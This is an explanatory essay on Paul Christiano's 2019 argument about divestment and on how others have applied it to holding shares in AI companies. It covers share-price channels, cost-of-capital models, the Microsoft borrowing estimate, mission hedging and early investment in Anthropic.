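# Paul Christiano on Divestment and Its Bearing on AI Company Shares

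## What Christiano said, and how a share purchase can reach a company

Divestment means selling, or declining to hold, a company's shares or bonds because of what the company does. Campaigners usually present it as a way to deprive a harmful industry of money, and sceptics usually reply that somebody else will buy whatever the campaigners sell. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that selling does less than campaigners tend to imply, but that the first sales cost an investor so little that they are worth making anyway. His examples were oil and animal farming. People who fear that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe have since applied his reasoning to whether they should hold shares in the companies that build it.

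Christiano trained as a theoretical computer scientist and works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he co-invented RLHF, a method of training AI models on human feedback, and once headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and would serve on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk.

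### Where the money goes when someone buys a share

A company receives money for its shares when it sells new ones, which is called primary issuance. This includes the new stock sold in a flotation, a later sale of extra stock by a listed company, and a funding round at a private start-up. Investors then trade the shares among themselves on the secondary market, and the company receives nothing from those trades. Someone who buys $1,000 of Microsoft shares through a broker is almost always paying another investor, so neither the purchase nor a later sale changes how much Microsoft has to spend on data centres.

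In *Ethical AI investments?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, an investor described selling shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The investor did not expect the sale to change the course of AI, but did not want to put money into "the end of humanity". One participant replied that it was hard to see how holding Google's stock could speed up AI research, but that investing directly in private AI companies would be much worse. The reply is right about funding rounds, where the investor's cash goes to the company. It is less clearly right about private companies in general, because an outsider can also buy existing shares from an employee, which is a secondary trade like any other.

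A purchase or sale on the secondary market can affect the company only through the share price. Another participant in *Ethical AI investments?* explained that selling slightly reduces demand for the shares, which even more slightly reduces their price, which more slightly still reduces the company's ability to raise money. How far the price moves depends on how much of the seller's withdrawn money other investors replace.

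### Three routes from the share price to the company's funds

The most direct loss comes when the company sells new shares. To raise $1 billion, a firm must issue 10 million shares at $100 each, or about 10.1 million at $99. At the lower price, existing owners give up slightly more of the firm's future profits for the same money. An expansion that was only just worth funding this way at $100 a share may not be worth it at $99.

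Companies also pay staff partly in stock and use it to buy other firms. If a company has promised an engineer $200,000 of stock and the share price falls from $100 to $99, it has to hand over about 2,020 shares instead of 2,000. In an acquisition, a given number of shares likewise buys slightly less. The share price can therefore affect a company that has not sold stock to investors for years, since it may still issue new shares to its employees.

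A longer comment in *Ethical AI investments?* describes all of these routes, using Microsoft as its example, and notes a complication with the first two. The number of Microsoft shares had fallen for several years in a row because the company was buying back more stock than it issued. On the commenter's crude model, selling Microsoft shares would therefore help the company by lowering the price it pays to buy them back.

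That model is probably too crude. A low share price also makes buybacks a more attractive use of cash than, say, another data centre, so the money a company saves need not go into the business. And buybacks do not cancel the effect of primary issuance. Another participant pointed out that if a company plans to buy back some stock and also sells an investor one dollar's worth of new stock, it has bought back a dollar less on balance and still has the investor's dollar. The Microsoft case does establish that the direction of the effect depends on what a company is doing with its shares at the time, and cannot be inferred from a fall in price alone.

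The third route is borrowing, where the direction of the effect is clearer. A company with a high share price could raise cash by selling stock if it got into trouble, so lenders see less risk of default and accept slightly lower interest. When the share price falls, lenders see more risk and the company pays a little more on new debt. The commenter thought this effect surely ran in the right direction, since no company takes out a negative amount of debt.

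Investors can also act on borrowing directly, by refusing to hold a company's bonds. Christiano chose this version when Robert Wiblin asked him how selling securities could reduce what a company produces. His example, in Wiblin and Harris's *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, was the American meat producer Tyson. Tyson wants to raise a dollar, so it offers investors an IOU that promises a larger sum in ten years. A short seller sells borrowed securities, which amounts to holding a negative quantity of them. In effect, the short seller goes to someone who was about to lend to Tyson and offers to take the dollar instead, promising to pay back whatever Tyson pays its bondholders. The lender is just as happy with that deal, but Tyson is still a dollar short and has lost a willing lender. It has to find another, who will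 want a bit more interest because they must carry more of Tyson's risk than before.

Selling Tyson bonds, or never buying them, has an effect in the same direction as shorting them. The short seller goes further, to a negative holding. Christiano said he found bonds simpler to think about but that shares probably worked out about the same.

In each case the company faces a higher cost of capital, the return that investors require before they will fund it. This has an effect outside the financial markets only if the company responds by doing less. A firm that depends on outside money to grow probably will, but one with more cash than good uses for it may not. The participant who doubted the effect of holding Google's stock did so for this reason, saying that Google was probably already spending as much on AI as it usefully could and was held back more by the difficulty of finding talented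 people and good research directions.

### What Christiano has said about investing

Christiano published *Analyzing divestment* on his blog, The Sideways View, on 25 May 2019. He used equations to estimate what divestment achieves and what it costs the investor. He said afterwards that the size of the effects had surprised him.

Christiano gave his fullest account of divestment in the podcast interview, released on 5 August 2019, when he was a researcher at OpenAI. Wiblin introduced the subject by noting that most people who had examined divestment from an effective altruist perspective had dismissed it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They reasoned that if you sell your shares, someone else will own them instead.

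According to Wiblin and Harris, Christiano began his answer with the ratio of benefits to costs. A small effect can be worth having if the cost is low enough, and he thought the first small divestment would cost almost nothing, because selling a tiny part of a diversified portfolio barely changes its risk. He then disputed the claim that other investors would replace all the money, because they would have to take on extra risk to do so. He noted that the sceptics' argument already relied on rational investors, so it was fair to ask what rational investors would really do.

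Christiano concluded that divestment is on balance a reasonable thing to do, though its impacts are "a lot smaller than people will often implicitly assume" when they pitch it. He said of effective altruists' earlier dismissals, "Maybe we shouldn't have been quite so down on it." He thought that if large fractions of investors took part, the amount of oil extracted or the number of chickens in captivity would fall meaningfully. Chickens seemed to him the better case for divestment, because money could shift towards producers with better welfare practices or towards other kinds of meat.

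Christiano also said that in some industries it might make sense to sell everything and then go short. He took this idea furthest when he compared divestment with ethical consumption. If demand for meat, the industry's workforce and the capital available to it all fell by 1%, output would fall by roughly 1% too, and the credit would have to be divided among consumers, workers and investors. The division depends on elasticities, meaning how strongly the amounts people supply or demand respond to price, and Christiano expected each group to get a nontrivial share. Under plausible assumptions, he thought, a person would get considerably more for their money from divesting than from changing what they eat. Someone who believed in ethical consumption might therefore be justified in replacing each dollar of animal-farming shares they would have held with a ten-dollar short position.

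Christiano qualified this seemingly large claim for divestment by explaining that he was comparing the first and cheapest steps of divesting with the last and hardest steps of giving up meat. Divestment would not compete with the first step of giving up meat, when a person skips it only on occasions when they hardly wanted it.

Wiblin asked why people could not buy a fund that leaves out the offending companies. Christiano replied that even a slight rise in management fees, from the roughly 0.07% that a cheap index fund charges to 0.1%, would be enough to make this not worthwhile. This follows from his argument that the benefit of divesting is tiny, since even a small fee can then outweigh it. He preferred the idea of a small separate fund that would short the worst companies and buy similar ones to balance the risk. Such a fund would make nothing on average, and an investor could put 0.1%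 or 1% of their money into it and leave the rest alone. He knew of no such fund but said he would be interested to see one.

When Wiblin promised listeners a link to the blog post, Christiano said he was concerned that it was "not the most careful or clear analysis". He expected to put up a more careful version at some point, and called the planned rewrite "just a fun exercise". He also said he had not carefully worked through the comparison with ethical consumption. His numbers from 2019 are best treated as a first pass.

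Four years later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast of 31 October 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano what his portfolio looked like. Christiano said he had tried to get rid of most of the AI holdings that could plausibly bear on his policy work. He mentioned his advocacy for responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models grow more capable, and his involvement with the AI company Anthropic. He still had "a bunch of hardware investments", which he said he needed to think about. They included some Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most advanced chips. He had also been betting against Nvidia since about 2016 and had lost badly.

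He gave financial reasons for preferring TSMC. Chip factories take years to build, so a sudden rise in demand for AI would make the existing ones extremely valuable. He thought Nvidia's lead in chip design was easier to copy, and that Google would have to be really incompetent not to catch up enough to undermine Nvidia's trillion-dollar valuation. His bet against Nvidia was therefore a forecast about its price rather than divestment, and he said nothing on the Dwarkesh Podcast to connect it with a wish to slow AI down.

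Christiano also did not say whether holding shares in AI companies speeds up AI. He had sold some AI investments to avoid conflicts of interest and kept others, but keeping them does not show that he judged owning them to be harmless. His published analysis of divestment concerns oil and animal farming, and other people extended it to AI.

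## Why other investors replace only part of what a seller withdraws

The objection that somebody else will buy the shares rests on the idea that markets correct mistaken prices. Max Carpendale, main author of a report on divestment for animal advocates, explained that in an efficient market, a share becomes undervalued if one person declines to buy it, which gives somebody else a reason to buy. If others buy until the price returns to where it started, the company has a different owner but just as much capital.

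Christiano accepted much of the sceptics' argument. He told Wiblin and Harris that divesting from oil does good only by raising investors' expected return from oil companies, and he agreed that a higher return attracts other investors. He disagreed about when those investors stop buying.

### Why buyers want a higher return

As oil becomes a larger part of someone's portfolio, the portfolio takes on more idiosyncratic risk, meaning ups and downs in the oil industry that don't follow the whole market. A collapse in the oil price barely hurts an investor with 2% of their money in oil, but badly hurts one with 20%. Each extra dollar of oil shares therefore adds more risk than the one before, so investors need a higher expected return to buy it. They stop buying when the extra return no longer makes up for the extra risk, which happens before they have replaced everything the divestors sold.

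The finance economists Berk and van Binsbergen describe the first part of this process in the same way in their slides, *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2023). A seller has to induce someone else to buy by accepting a lower price, and the lower price raises the company's cost of capital.

Suppose 25 investors own all 100 shares of a company, four each. They all expect a share to pay out $110, but because of the risk, they value each additional share less. The first is worth $108 to them, the second $106, the third $104, the fourth $102, and a fifth would be worth $100. Alice then sells her four shares on moral grounds. The other 24 investors already have four each, so they will only buy more for less than $102. If each buys a sixth of a share, the price falls by about 33 cents, from $102 to $101.67.

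The remaining investors won't buy enough to remove the discount and return the price to $102, because each now owns slightly more of the company than before, and at that larger holding another share is worth only $101.67 to them. Only a rich investor who did not mind risk at all could undo the fall completely. Without one, the discount grows as more people leave. If 15 of the 25 sell out, the other ten have to hold ten shares each, and the price falls to $90.

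Real markets have far more than 25 investors, so one person's sale moves the price far less, but it lowers the company's total value by about the same amount. If the company had 2,500 investors and 10,000 shares, Alice's sale would lower the price by only about a third of a cent, across 100 times as many shares. The company's total value would fall by about $32, compared with $33 in the small market.

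### Why the first sale costs almost nothing

Christiano said that "the first epsilon divestment will tend to be literally free", where epsilon means a very small amount. He reasoned that the benefit is first-order and the cost second-order, meaning that the benefit grows in proportion to the amount sold while the cost grows with its square. Selling twice as much therefore does twice as much good at four times the cost.

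The square comes from the way a sensible investor chooses how much to hold. The figures in this example are illustrative and are not Christiano's. Suppose an investor has $100,000, of which $10,000 is in a group of harmful companies. The group's idiosyncratic volatility is 20%, so in about two years out of three its return, apart from market-wide movements, is within 20 percentage points of what investors expected. The investor's risk aversion, a measure of how much return they would give up to avoid risk, is 2. Then $10,000 is the right holding if the companies offer an extra return of 0.8 percentage points a year for their idiosyncratic risk.

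If the investor sells $1,000 of the shares, they lose $8 a year of expected extra return. They also get rid of some risk, and they would have paid $7.60 a year to be rid of it. The net cost is 40 cents a year. If they sell all $10,000, they lose $80 of expected return and escape risk that they valued at $40, so the net cost is $40. They have sold ten times as much at a hundred times the cost. The last $1,000 in the holding was only just worth having, whereas the first $1,000 earned almost the same return for very little risk. The general formula is:

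yearly cost = ½ × risk aversion × variance × (change in portfolio share)² × wealth

Variance is the square of volatility, so here it is 0.04. The cost is the guaranteed sum that would leave the investor as well off as before, not a loss they should expect to see in any particular year.

### How much capital a sale removes

When someone sells, other investors absorb part of the amount and the companies do without the rest. One change brings about both, because a higher required return persuades investors to hold more and companies to use less. Let *a* be the rise in return that investors require for each dollar they absorb, and *b* the rise it takes to make companies give up a dollar. The two rises must be equal once the market settles, which gives:

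fall in company capital = amount sold × a / (a + b)

If investors need little incentive to buy more, *a* is small and they replace nearly everything the seller withdraws. If companies readily cut back when capital gets more expensive, *b* is small and the sale has a larger effect.

Suppose all investors together have $100 trillion and the same risk aversion as the seller. The harmful companies use $10 trillion of capital and would use 10% less, or $1 trillion, for each extra percentage point of return they had to pay. With 20% volatility, investors want an extra 0.08 percentage points of return for each $1 trillion of shares they take on. Since it takes a full percentage point to reduce the companies' capital by $1 trillion, the companies lose 0.08 / (1 + 0.08), or about 7%, of the money the seller withdraws. Other investors replace the remaining 93%.

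A $1 billion sale would raise the return investors require by less than one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, too little to detect in market data. But the increase applies to companies using $10 trillion of capital, and they would respond by using about $74 million less.

If the single investor sells $1,000, about $74 stays out of the companies, at a cost of 40 cents a year for as long as the investor stays out. Selling $10,000 keeps out about $740 at a cost of $40 a year. Christiano claimed in his blog post that an investor could "sacrifice <$1 to reduce EvilCo's output by >$5", where EvilCo is an imaginary harmful company. His figure is for output rather than capital, so it cannot be compared directly with the figures here.

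Christiano expected the effect of divestment to grow roughly in proportion as more people joined in. In this example it does at first, but it later grows faster because fewer investors are left to absorb the shares. If investors with a tenth of the world's wealth sold all their shares in the harmful companies, those companies would use about 0.8% less capital. If investors with half of the wealth did so, the companies would use about 7% less.

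The paper *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) presents a fuller model that depends on similar quantities. It approximates the change in the cost of capital from three numbers: the fraction of capital that socially conscious investors hold, the fraction of the economy that the targeted firms make up, and the correlation between those firms' returns and those of the rest of the stock market. Correlation matters because an industry that moves closely with the rest of the market has little idiosyncratic risk, so investors can hold more of it without changing the risk of their portfolios much.

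### Why more replacement does not make divestment a worse deal

The 7% depends heavily on the assumed volatility, and a sceptic could fairly argue that the true figure is lower. Christiano also observed that this hardly changes how good a deal divestment is for the seller, because two effects cancel out. If an industry has little idiosyncratic risk, other investors replace almost everything a seller withdraws, but the industry also pays almost no extra return for that risk, so the seller gives up almost nothing by leaving.

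With the other assumptions held fixed, selling $1,000 has these results:

| Idiosyncratic volatility | Yearly cost to the seller | Fall in company capital | Fall in capital per dollar of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.10 | $20 | $196 |
| 20% | $0.40 | $74 | $185 |
| 40% | $1.60 | $242 | $152 |

From the first row to the last, the cost to the seller rises sixteenfold and the effect rises about twelvefold, so the ratio of effect to cost falls by less than a quarter. The ratio changes much less than either number because risk aversion raises both. It makes selling more costly for the seller and makes other investors more reluctant to replace the seller's investment.

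The cancellation works best when other investors replace nearly everything the seller withdraws, and it starts to weaken in the last row. It also assumes that the seller minds risk about as much as everyone else. A seller who is twice as averse to risk would bear twice the cost for the same effect.

The cancellation also does not cover the time and trouble of selling. At a volatility of 1%, selling $1,000 would remove 20 cents of capital at a cost of a tenth of a cent a year. The ratio is still about 200 to 1, but the sale would not be worth even a minute of anyone's time. Christiano made a similar distinction when he said that the degree of replacement affects how much good someone could do by organising a divestment fund, but not how attractive the fund would be to an individual investor.

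### How far to go, and the long/short fund

Each further dollar costs more to sell than the last, so an investor should stop at a point that depends on how much they care about keeping capital out of the harmful companies. In the example, someone who would pay 10 cents a year to keep out a dollar of capital should sell about $9,300 of their $10,000. Someone who would pay 20 cents should sell everything and then short about $8,500 more. The cost of each further dollar keeps rising in the same way after the investor's holding reaches zero, which is how Christiano could say that it might often make sense to divest completely, or even to go "100% or 200% short".

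Christiano's proposed fund would keep that cost down by buying shares that move with the ones it shorts. He gave the example of two poultry producers, one of which treats its birds substantially worse. A rise in the price of feed would probably hurt both. A fund that shorts the worse producer and buys the better one would lose on one position roughly what it gained on the other, leaving it mainly with risks specific to each firm. If each share had a volatility of 30% and the correlation between them were 0.9, the pair would have a fifth of the variance of the short position alone, and would therefore cost a fifth as much to hold.

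Christiano thought that such a pair could carry little risk compared with its effect on the two companies' access to capital, but he said the analysis was complicated. One complication is his own cancellation result. If the fund can hold the pair at little risk, other investors can also take the opposite position at little risk, buying the worse producer and selling the better one until they have undone most of the effect. Low risk alone therefore doesn't give the fund an advantage over them. A better reason to expect an advantage is that the two firms sell nearly the same product. Customers will switch between them for a small difference in price, so a small difference in the cost of capital could move a lot of production from one to the other. Shrinking the poultry industry as a whole would be harder.

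The fund also needs something acceptable to buy. Christiano did not apply this strategy to AI, where the choice would be awkward because the shares that move most closely with one developer's are probably those of other developers and the companies that make their chips. An investor who shorted one company's shares and bought another's to balance the risk would make capital cheaper for a company they might also want to slow down. That could make sense for someone who thought one developer much more careful than its rivals, but it would do little for someone worried about the pace of the whole industry.

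### How investors share the credit with consumers and workers

Workers and consumers can be replaced in much the same way as investors. Wiblin asked whether refusing to work for a harmful company was similar to divesting, and Christiano said it was fairly analogous. When people refuse, the industry has to raise wages a little, which brings in other workers. The size of the effect depends on how far wages have to rise. Similarly, when some people stop buying meat, its price falls and others eat more.

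This explains how Christiano divides the credit for a 1% fall in output, since each group's share depends on how reluctant others are to take its place. If investors were as indifferent to risk as the usual objection implies, those who divested would get no credit, and consumers and workers would share all of it. Under the assumptions above, a 1% withdrawal of capital by itself would reduce the capital in use by about 0.07%. If output fell by the same percentage, investors would get about 7% of the credit.

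A 7% share of the credit is compatible with Christiano's view that divesting can achieve more for its cost than ethical consumption, because selling the first $1,000 costs only 40 cents a year. The comparison would change if investors' share of the credit were close to zero but the cost of selling were not, which his cancellation result makes unlikely.

### When the first sale is not free

All of this assumes the investor starts with the amount they would prefer to hold on financial grounds. That is roughly true of someone who owns an index fund and trusts the market's prices, but an index fund owner who thinks AI shares are underpriced already holds less than they would like.

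Suppose this second person expects the shares to return 2 percentage points a year more than other investors expect. Selling $1,000 of them then costs $20 a year in forgone profit, plus the 40 cents for risk. The sale still removes about $74 of capital, but that is less than $4 for each dollar of yearly cost, down from $185. Christiano did not discuss AI shares here, but the point matters for people who worry about AI, because many of them expect it to advance faster than other investors do and may therefore think the shares are underpriced.

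Selling can also benefit the seller financially. An engineer at an AI company whose salary and stock both depend on the industry is probably more financially dependent on AI than they would choose to be as an investor. Selling some AI shares would reduce that risk, so the first sale would leave them better off even if it had no effect on the company.

Practical costs do not shrink with the size of the sale the way risk does. The small rise in fund fees that Christiano objected to comes to about $30 a year on $100,000, which is 75 times the cost in risk of selling the first $1,000. Tax can matter more. If the shares have doubled since the investor bought them, half the proceeds are taxable gain, so at a 15% rate, selling $1,000 of shares brings forward $75 in tax.

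## How large the effect is for AI companies, and who disputes it

Before Christiano wrote about divestment, Hauke Hillebrandt (2018) proposed a rival strategy for effective altruists in *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*. He advised donors to buy shares in the companies they oppose and give the profits to groups that fight them. In April 2020 Jonas Vollmer asked him whether Christiano's post changed this advice. Hillebrandt replied that he might not completely understand Christiano's argument and that more people should look into it, but that he still thought divestment was not worth it.

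### Whether the share price recovers

Hillebrandt doubted that divestment moves share prices much, and cited a report he had written with John Halstead. In a 2019 talk, Halstead described evidence from companies that join the S&P 500. Index fund managers have to buy these companies' shares whatever they think of the companies, so economists can see the effect of extra demand alone. Halstead said the price rises at first but probably returns to its old level within about six months.

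This evidence counts against a large lasting effect, but Christiano's argument requires only a small one. Share prices move so much over six months for other reasons that nobody could tell a full recovery from a 93% recovery. Under the risk argument, there is no reason to expect the remaining 7% of the drop to fade, because whoever bought the extra shares carries the extra risk for as long as they hold them.

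Other research suggests that prices respond more than Hillebrandt thought. Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, reviewed estimates for individual companies and concluded that buying 1% of a company's shares raises their price by about 1%. Standard financial models predict almost no change. Their own main finding is a larger effect for the stock market as a whole, whose value rises by about $5 when $1 moves from bonds into shares. But someone who sells Microsoft to buy other shares keeps their money in the stock market, so the estimate for individual companies is the better guide in that case.

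A fall in a company's market value is mostly a loss for its shareholders. Suppose investors sell $1 million of shares and the company's total value falls by $1 million. If the company issues new shares worth 1% of its value each year, it raises about $10,000 less that year.

### How much of the effect reaches the company

Hillebrandt next objected that most share trading is secondary and that cash-rich industries don't need to raise money. He also cited the Modigliani–Miller theorem, which holds that under ideal conditions a company's value does not depend on how it divides its funding between shares and debt. The theorem does little to support his objection, because divestment works by raising the return investors require, and a company cannot escape that just by changing its mix of shares and debt.

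How far the required return rises is a question that Berk and van Binsbergen answer with a formula:

change in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × targeted firms' share of the market × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

Here γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that divests, and ρ is the correlation between the targeted firms' returns and those of other firms. The market risk premium, put at 6%, is the extra yearly return investors expect from shares over safe assets. Strictly, the formula gives the change in the gap between the targeted firms' cost of capital and that of other firms.

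*The Impact of Impact Investing* applies its model to American companies that an ethical index leaves out. These companies made up 27% of the market, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the companies in the index. If investors with 2% of wealth divest, the gap in the cost of capital between the two groups widens by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If investors with a third of wealth divest, it widens by 10.6 basis points. Divestors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth to move the cost of capital by a full percentage point, according to the passage of the paper quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Engagement better than divestment for dirty companies*. Co-author Jonathan Berk put the threshold at 86% in Stanford Graduate School of Business' interview *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. He said that a change of less than one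 basis point "cannot possibly make a difference to corporate investment".

Their numbers are nevertheless compatible with Christiano's argument. If companies use 10% less capital for each percentage-point rise in its cost, as in the earlier illustration, a rise of 0.44 basis points reduces the targeted firms' capital by 0.044%. Berk and van Binsbergen value the American stock market at about $50 trillion in 2021, which makes the reduction about $6 billion. The divestors would otherwise have held about $270 billion of these firms' shares, so each dollar they withdrew would remove about 2 cents of capital, compared with 7 cents in that illustration.

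The disagreement is mainly about whether such a small change matters. Berk is probably right that no manager would cancel a project over half a basis point. Many companies pick a round number as the return a project must earn and keep it for years. But they sometimes revise it, and a slightly higher cost of capital makes an upward revision slightly more likely. Across thousands of companies, the average effect can still be roughly proportional to the change in the cost of capital, unless managers completely ignore the return investors require.

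Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for an effect in market data. They found that a company's share price rose by 0.24% when it joined the ethical index, which they could not distinguish from zero. But if a share's price moves by about 20% for each percentage point change in required return, a 0.24% rise corresponds to a 1.2 basis point fall in required return, which is more than their model predicts. The test was too noisy to rule out an effect of the size in dispute.

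No one in this debate has applied the formula to AI companies. If AI companies made up 30% of the market and had a correlation of 0.8 with the rest of the market, the same calculation would give about 7 cents per dollar. The least certain input is how much less AI companies would build if capital cost more.

### The first dollar and the total

Hillebrandt agreed with Christiano that the first unit of divestment is free, but thought the post overemphasized this. He argued that the cost rises with each further sale, and that a divestment fund would be expensive to set up and appeal to few people. The total benefit would then be small even if the first dollars divested did a lot of good.

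He is right about the total, and this is a good reason not to spend years building a divestment movement. It is a weaker reason for an individual to keep their shares, since they can sell a few without a fund or a movement. Vollmer found the objection convincing in general but thought it might not apply to AI, because concerned donors own so little of the big technology companies.

Hillebrandt also considered the case where each dollar of cost removes $10 of output. Eliminating the fossil fuel industry, with revenue of about $10 trillion a year, would then cost $1 trillion, and he thought clean energy research would be a better use of the money. Vollmer applied this assumption to AI and estimated that reducing the largest technology companies' output by 1% would cost around $10 billion. That estimate looks too high, because at ten to one it implies total output of $10 trillion, which is Hillebrandt's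 figure for fossil fuels and far more than the technology companies sell.

Neither calculation really tests Christiano's claim, because he did not expect the ratio for the first sales to stay the same if investors kept selling until an industry disappeared. A small sale also does not use up money that could go to research. In the earlier illustration, an investor who sells $1,000 of shares gives up 40 cents a year and can still donate the rest.

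Hillebrandt also doubted the effect because he thought that if a dollar could remove more than $5 of a company's output, firms could dominate a market by shorting their competitors. But a firm gains only the profit on the sales it picks up. If it won half of the $5 at a 10% profit margin, it would make 25 cents.

### The Microsoft estimate

The most detailed estimate for an AI company comes from a participant in *Ethical AI investments?*, who in 2023 calculated the effect of selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares. The participant counted only the effect on borrowing, because Microsoft was buying back more stock than it issued.

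Microsoft's shares cost about $300 each, and the company owed about $60 billion. The participant guessed that it could borrow at 2%, and that the rate would rise to 4% if the share price fell by $200. If the relationship is linear, each one-cent drop in the price would add 0.0001 percentage points to the rate, or $60,000 a year in interest on $60 billion. The participant then guessed that the sale would lower the price by one cent for one month, which would cost Microsoft $5,000. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending went to AI, its AI work would lose $500. The participant called this negligible, but added that the error bars were larger than the estimate.

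The participant suspected that one cent was a big overestimate, and the research on individual companies supports this. Microsoft had about 7.4 billion shares, so a one-cent fall would cut its value by $74 million, roughly 250 times the amount sold. If its value fell only by the amount sold, the price would drop by about 0.004 cents. But the assumed duration of a month may be far too short. A 0.004-cent drop lasting 20 years would cost Microsoft the same $5,000, so the two errors could roughly cancel.

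The guess about interest rates probably overstates the effect. Lenders worry when a share price falls by two-thirds because that usually means the business is in trouble, but they learn nothing about the business from a sale on moral grounds. The last step probably understates the effect. Another participant observed that Microsoft might spend most of an extra dollar on AI even if it spends little of its average dollar that way. In that case AI work would lose between $2,500 and $5,000, or about 1 to 2 cents for each dollar sold. The estimate also includes only the extra interest, not any projects that Microsoft would drop because borrowing costs more.

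The participant showed that buying a dollar of a company's shares cannot make the company more than a dollar richer. If buying $1,000 of Microsoft shares made Microsoft more than $1,000 richer, Microsoft could profit by buying the shares itself, and it would keep buying until the opportunity was gone. The other participant reached the same limit by imagining that Microsoft sells a new share directly to the investor and receives the full price.

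### Cash-rich companies that now borrow

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, advised in March 2023 against investing in any AI company that could be short of funds. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, arguing that they had essentially unlimited cash and that their share prices made little difference to their funding.

In an EA Forum discussion of this advice, one commenter suggested that donors should hold technology shares if AI safety groups were shorter of cash than technology companies, so as to have more to give those groups. If the companies were shorter of cash, donors should perhaps sell, even at a loss. The commenter leaned towards thinking that investing was not so bad, but was not confident because the size of the effect in Christiano's analysis had been a surprise.

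In 2026 a LessWrong user called ashl argued that the exception for cash-rich companies was out of date, because even Google was now borrowing to build data centres. The user cited projections that big technology firms would raise hundreds of billions of dollars that year.

The estimate for Microsoft was based on steady debt of $60 billion. A company that issued $60 billion of new ten-year bonds in one year would commit to ten times as much interest. With the same guesses about prices and rates, selling $300,000 of its shares would cost the company about $50,000 over the life of the bonds, or 17 cents per dollar sold. That is probably too high, because the estimate is based on a steep rise in interest rates.

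These companies' heavy borrowing undermines the reason Mowshowitz and Hillebrandt gave for treating the effect as close to zero. It also makes bonds more important, since anyone who buys a new bond from Google is supplying it with cash. But it does not prove that the companies would build less if raising money cost slightly more. If they are waiting for chips or electricity, the main effect may be on the prices they pay for those inputs.

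### Keeping the shares and donating the profits

A METR employee replied to ashl that donations matter so much more than investments that concerned people should hold technology shares and give away the extra profit. METR is a nonprofit with about 35 staff that measures what AI models can do.

The employee supposed that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, would spend $2 trillion on the AI build-out over the next couple of years, or $1 trillion if governments or companies paused AI development. METR might have a 2.5% chance of contributing substantially to a pause, and might deserve 10% of the credit. In expectation, METR would then reduce spending by $2.5 billion. If another $50 million could double this effect, each dollar donated would reduce spending by $50.

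On the other side, the employee imagined someone investing $5 billion in Nvidia, with half of it going directly into the build-out. A $50 million donation would offset that $2.5 billion, so the investor would come out ahead if Nvidia returned just 1% more than the alternative. Nvidia had beaten the S&P 500 by about 500% over the previous five years.

The assumption that half the money reaches the build-out is very generous to ashl. The assumption about donations is generous in the other direction. The 2.5% applies only to worlds where AI looks unacceptably dangerous, for example, but the calculation does not reduce the result for the chance that it never does. The extra return needed to break even depends on both:

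| AI spending added per dollar invested | Each donated dollar removes $50 | Removes $5 | Removes $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 7 cents | 0.14% | 1.4% | 7% |

With an effect of a few cents per dollar, the argument holds even if donations are ten times less effective than the employee guessed. But it requires an extra return, which Nvidia's past performance does not guarantee. An investor who thinks the market prices AI shares correctly should expect only a modest reward for the added risk. The argument also requires investors to actually donate the money. One critic, in a comment on *AI stocks could crash*, complained that investors put off selling and giving while prices rise, and that owning the shares gives them a conflict of interest over a pause.

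ashl's own objection was that AI companies can spend money on lobbying, which might be just as effective per dollar. The METR employee answered that a company worth trillions has already taken its best lobbying opportunities, so a little more money would not buy another one as good.

Mission hedging is a reason to hold the shares even if their average return is no higher. Hillebrandt illustrated it with a $1 million climate endowment. A fossil fuel portfolio earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, an average of $35,000, while a normal portfolio earns $50,000 either way. But each $1,000 donated buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe, so the fossil fuel portfolio buys an average of 3,050 years and the normal one 2,750.

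Vollmer made a quick estimate for AI in 2021. He assumed that if advanced AI came soon, AI shares would return 20% a year and money would be ten times as useful. On those assumptions, the hedge was worth an extra 2% a year. Michael Dickens, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that the higher volatility of AI shares reduces a portfolio's long-run growth. His correction turned the 2% gain into a 1.1% loss. If money were a hundred times as useful, though, the hedge would be worth 24% a year. A later analysis, *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, found that hedging usually did worse than a well-diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. One problem was that a simple hedge portfolio would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress.

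### Private rounds and new listings

Hillebrandt cautioned that mission hedging can backfire when other investors would not have supplied the money, as with seed funding for a start-up. Early investments in AI companies come closest to this case.

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. He did not want to signal that starting another AI company was good for safety, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in its favour. These reasons would hold even if another investor had put in the money instead.

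Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, did invest in that round. He said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would otherwise have funded Anthropic from the start. He also argued that he can give more when his wealth grows, and that safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly. This is mission hedging, but Tallinn acknowledged that he cannot easily sell shares in private companies, so the profits may arrive too late for him to donate if advanced AI comes very soon.

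Another LessWrong user objected that early investors are much harder to replace than later ones. The user also said that support from people known for caring about safety had helped Anthropic recruit. Tallinn found this plausible but was not sure. If it is true, an early investor can help a company by more than the amount they invest, because the one-dollar limit covers only money.

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. A listing should make it easier for early shareholders to sell and donate. People who buy new shares in the offering will fund the company, but declining to buy may achieve little. If investors want more shares than are on sale, someone else will buy the declined shares, and Anthropic will raise less only if the lost demand lowers the offer price.

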